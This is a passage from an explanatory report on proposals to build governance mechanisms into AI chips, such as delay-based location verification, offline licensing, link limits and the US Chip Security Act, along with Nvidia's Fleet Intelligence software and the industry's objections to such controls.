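Two reports in January 2024 brought such ideas into the debate over AI chips. *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argued that many chips already had most of the necessary functions. It pointed to iPhones, which refuse unauthorised apps, and to games that use a security chip in the player's PC to catch cheats. RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, considered whether built-in restrictions could make it safe to exempt some chips from export controls.

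Location verification, the proposal closest to use, is aimed at smuggling. In a 2025 CNAS report, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* lists satellite positioning among the options, but satellite signals are weak inside buildings and fairly easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, preferred measuring delays. Erich Grunewald of the institute explains the method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply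 means the chip is nearby.

Suppose a chip is meant to be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from a landmark in Singapore. If its reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 1,500 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 750 kilometres of the landmark. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A reply after 20 milliseconds would not show which city the chip is in, because a slow network in Kuala Lumpur could cause the same delay.

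AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* says fewer than 500 landmarks are needed for good accuracy worldwide. It also quotes James Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer, who didn't think the necessary firmware update would be much work for Nvidia.

The method relies on the secret key that identifies the chip. Someone who extracted the key could use a computer in Malaysia to respond in place of a chip in China. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026), Tee and Happel propose recognising each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware instead. Their method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests, and an attacker with time and money would be a greater challenge.

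### Licences, links and flexible guarantees

A chip that reports its location can still run anywhere. With offline licensing, it would need a signed digital licence for a certain amount of work, and would slow down or stop when the licence ran out. The operator could load the licence from a memory stick, so the chip would never have to be online. If licences lasted 90 days, a stolen chip would work for 90 days at most. In 2024, Petrie published a version that would need only new firmware, but firmware protection is generally easier to defeat than protection designed into the circuits.

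RAND's report also examined a limit on links between chips, which it called a "fixed set". A chip would exchange data at full speed with a small group of other chips chosen in advance, and only slowly with the rest. This would hinder large training runs much more than serving customers. In the earlier example, a group of chips exchanged 20 gigabytes of weight changes after every half-second of arithmetic. Over a link limited to 1 gigabyte a second, each exchange would take 20 seconds, so training would run about 40 times slower. An answer to a customer, by contrast, is only a few kilobytes of text.

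Software could weaken this limit. In 2023 Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a training method in which groups of chips work separately and combine their results about 500 times less often. Exchanging 20 gigabytes after every 250 seconds of arithmetic would lengthen training by only 8%. DeepMind tested the method on small language models, so the results don't show how well it works on the largest ones. But DeepSeek's work on the H800 showed that limiting the links between chips gives developers a strong reason to rely on them less.

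Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple described the most ambitious proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, in a 2025 report. Each accelerator would get an extra processor that checked its work against a set of rules, and an enclosure would protect both from tampering. The rules could change after the sale. For example, two countries might agree that no chip would join a training run above a certain size without approval from both. Each country could inspect the design to make sure it did nothing else.

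The flexibility avoids a weakness of Nvidia's mining limit, which could recognise only the calculation Nvidia had planned for. But whoever controlled the updates could also disable a rival's data centres, so buyers would have to trust the process for approving updates as well as the chip.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to requiring the simplest of these measures. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

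The bill isn't law yet, but it is now likely to be part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it along with two other chip bills, one of which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last one needed.

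The final wording could still change, but the best guide to it may be the version Huizenga offered in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on AI chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be a circuit, a regular inspection, a statement from an American company that it still has its chips, or a location check by landmark server.

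The text doesn't direct the department to require a kill switch, a mechanism that disables a chip outside a permitted area, or location checks that need physical changes to hardware. It excludes chips that companies don't design or market for data centres, so game cards would again be exempt. It doesn't apply to factories unless they also design the chips, and the department could waive the requirements if they harmed American competitiveness too much.

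Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections needn't be a surprise. If a tenth of the chips at a site are missing, an inspector who checks 30 at random has a 96% chance of noticing, but an operator who knows the date can borrow replacements for the day.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the department would need only the equivalent of ten more employees to run the scheme, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. That estimate covers writing the rules, handling licences and reporting to Congress, so it gives little indication of what a large programme of inspections would cost.

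### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia has built its own location check, which customers install themselves. The software began as a way for customers to monitor their chips' performance, according to Chinascope. It estimates a chip's location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers. Nvidia announced it as Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 but wouldn't tell Reuters whether it could prevent smuggling, Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports.

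On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* had already reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia must join a monitoring programme to become official partners. Nvidia's chips are scarce enough that companies have reason to accept such conditions, much as players accepted Microsoft's restrictions to get the games.

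Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, which is few compared with Nvidia's sales. If Nvidia earns about $50,000 for each GPU, including the GPU's share of the rack, it sells about 2 million a quarter. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a customer who refuses.

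Voltgrid News also reports an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that ping-based checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is easily enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but perhaps not whether it is in Singapore or a data centre just across the Malaysian border. A location check can't show who is using a chip, so it wouldn't catch a Chinese company renting one remotely.

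Fleet Intelligence's proof of identity reportedly works only on Blackwell and Rubin chips. Older hardware may not be the reason for this limit, because Transformer reports a successful demonstration of delay-based checks on the older H100 chips.

### Nvidia's objections and the replies

David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, made the company's case against built-in controls in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025). He argued that hackers would also target any built-in way to disable a chip. His main example was the Clipper chip of 1993, which the US government designed to encrypt phone calls while officials held spare keys to decrypt them. A researcher soon found a flaw in it, and hardly anyone bought the phones. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* makes the same objection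 to location checks.

The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that chips already send out data about their temperature and power use, and that adding location would require little technical change. Reber's argument is much stronger against offline licensing and flexible guarantees, which could disable a chip, than against a check that only answers a message. Even so, Nvidia's own security code can contain a serious mistake, as it did in the Switch.

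The industry has also questioned whether location checks are feasible. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment. Even without Foster's account, Fleet Intelligence makes it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible, at least rough checks on chips whose owners cooperate.

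Lost trust is a more serious problem. In July 2025, shortly after the United States allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to resume, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether the chip had a backdoor. Nvidia said it did not. No law required location checks at the time, so talk of tracking alone gave China a reason, or an excuse, to distrust the chips. Promising that a check reveals only a chip's identity and location may do little to reassure buyers who doubt the company making the promise.

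Nvidia also fears losing sales to foreign rivals whose chips have no such checks. The CAIS Action Fund thinks the checks would increase sales, because officials could approve more exports if they were able to detect smuggling. Huizenga's text asks the Commerce Department to recommend looser controls for chips with security mechanisms. But the department wouldn't have to adopt its own recommendations, so companies would bear the costs before they knew whether the controls would be loosened.

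### Who could require a restriction, and when

Architects have to plan for a restriction at the start of a design if it needs new circuits. After tape-out, a company can still add restrictions through firmware, and after the sale it can rely on updates, contracts and inspections.

| Who | How they could require it | Deadline for new circuits | What they can still do later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Its own decision | Before it fixes the architecture | Change firmware, drivers and sales terms |
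| API owner | Conditions for running software | Before designers choose features | Refuse drivers that lack a check |
| Standards body | A shared specification | Before designers choose features | Specify firmware and tests |
| Large buyer | A purchase contract | Before the specification is final | Demand firmware and audits with the next order |
| Government | A law or export licence | Two to three years before chips must comply | Require location software and inspections |

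Microsoft could make demands of every graphics chip company because it owned Direct3D and they didn't. AI has no close equivalent. Nvidia owns CUDA, the most important API, and also designs the chips it runs on. PyTorch, which many developers use to build neural networks, is open source, so anyone could delete a check from it.

Standards bodies can make a feature cheap and common, but they can't force anyone to use it. The Open Compute Project, which published the microscaling standard, also hosts Caliptra, an open design for the part of a chip that holds its identity and checks its startup software. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia launched Caliptra in 2022 to protect their own data centres, but a location check could also build on such a part.

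Large buyers have the most power over a new design, as the console makers showed, but today's buyers have different interests from Microsoft's. A cloud company wants a chip that can prove its identity and keep data secret, because this protects its customers. It has little reason to pay for a chip that stops working when a licence runs out. OpenAI could have built such a restriction into Jalapeño, but it would mainly have limited OpenAI's own use of the chip.

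That leaves governments as the most likely source of restrictions that buyers don't want. If the Chip Security Act becomes law this month on Huizenga's terms, the first requirements would be due by December 2027. Nearly every chip on sale by then already has a finished or nearly finished design, so the requirements would have to rely on inspections, firmware and whatever security circuits the chips already have.

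The Commerce Department would then have until December 2028 to assess stronger mechanisms, and two more years to require them. Rehman finds four years far too long, which seems right for firmware. But the deadline is rather tight if a mechanism needs new circuits, because a designer who waited for the assessment could not get a chip on sale until between December 2030 and December 2031. The department could save a year or two by telling designers what it wants before it finishes the assessment.
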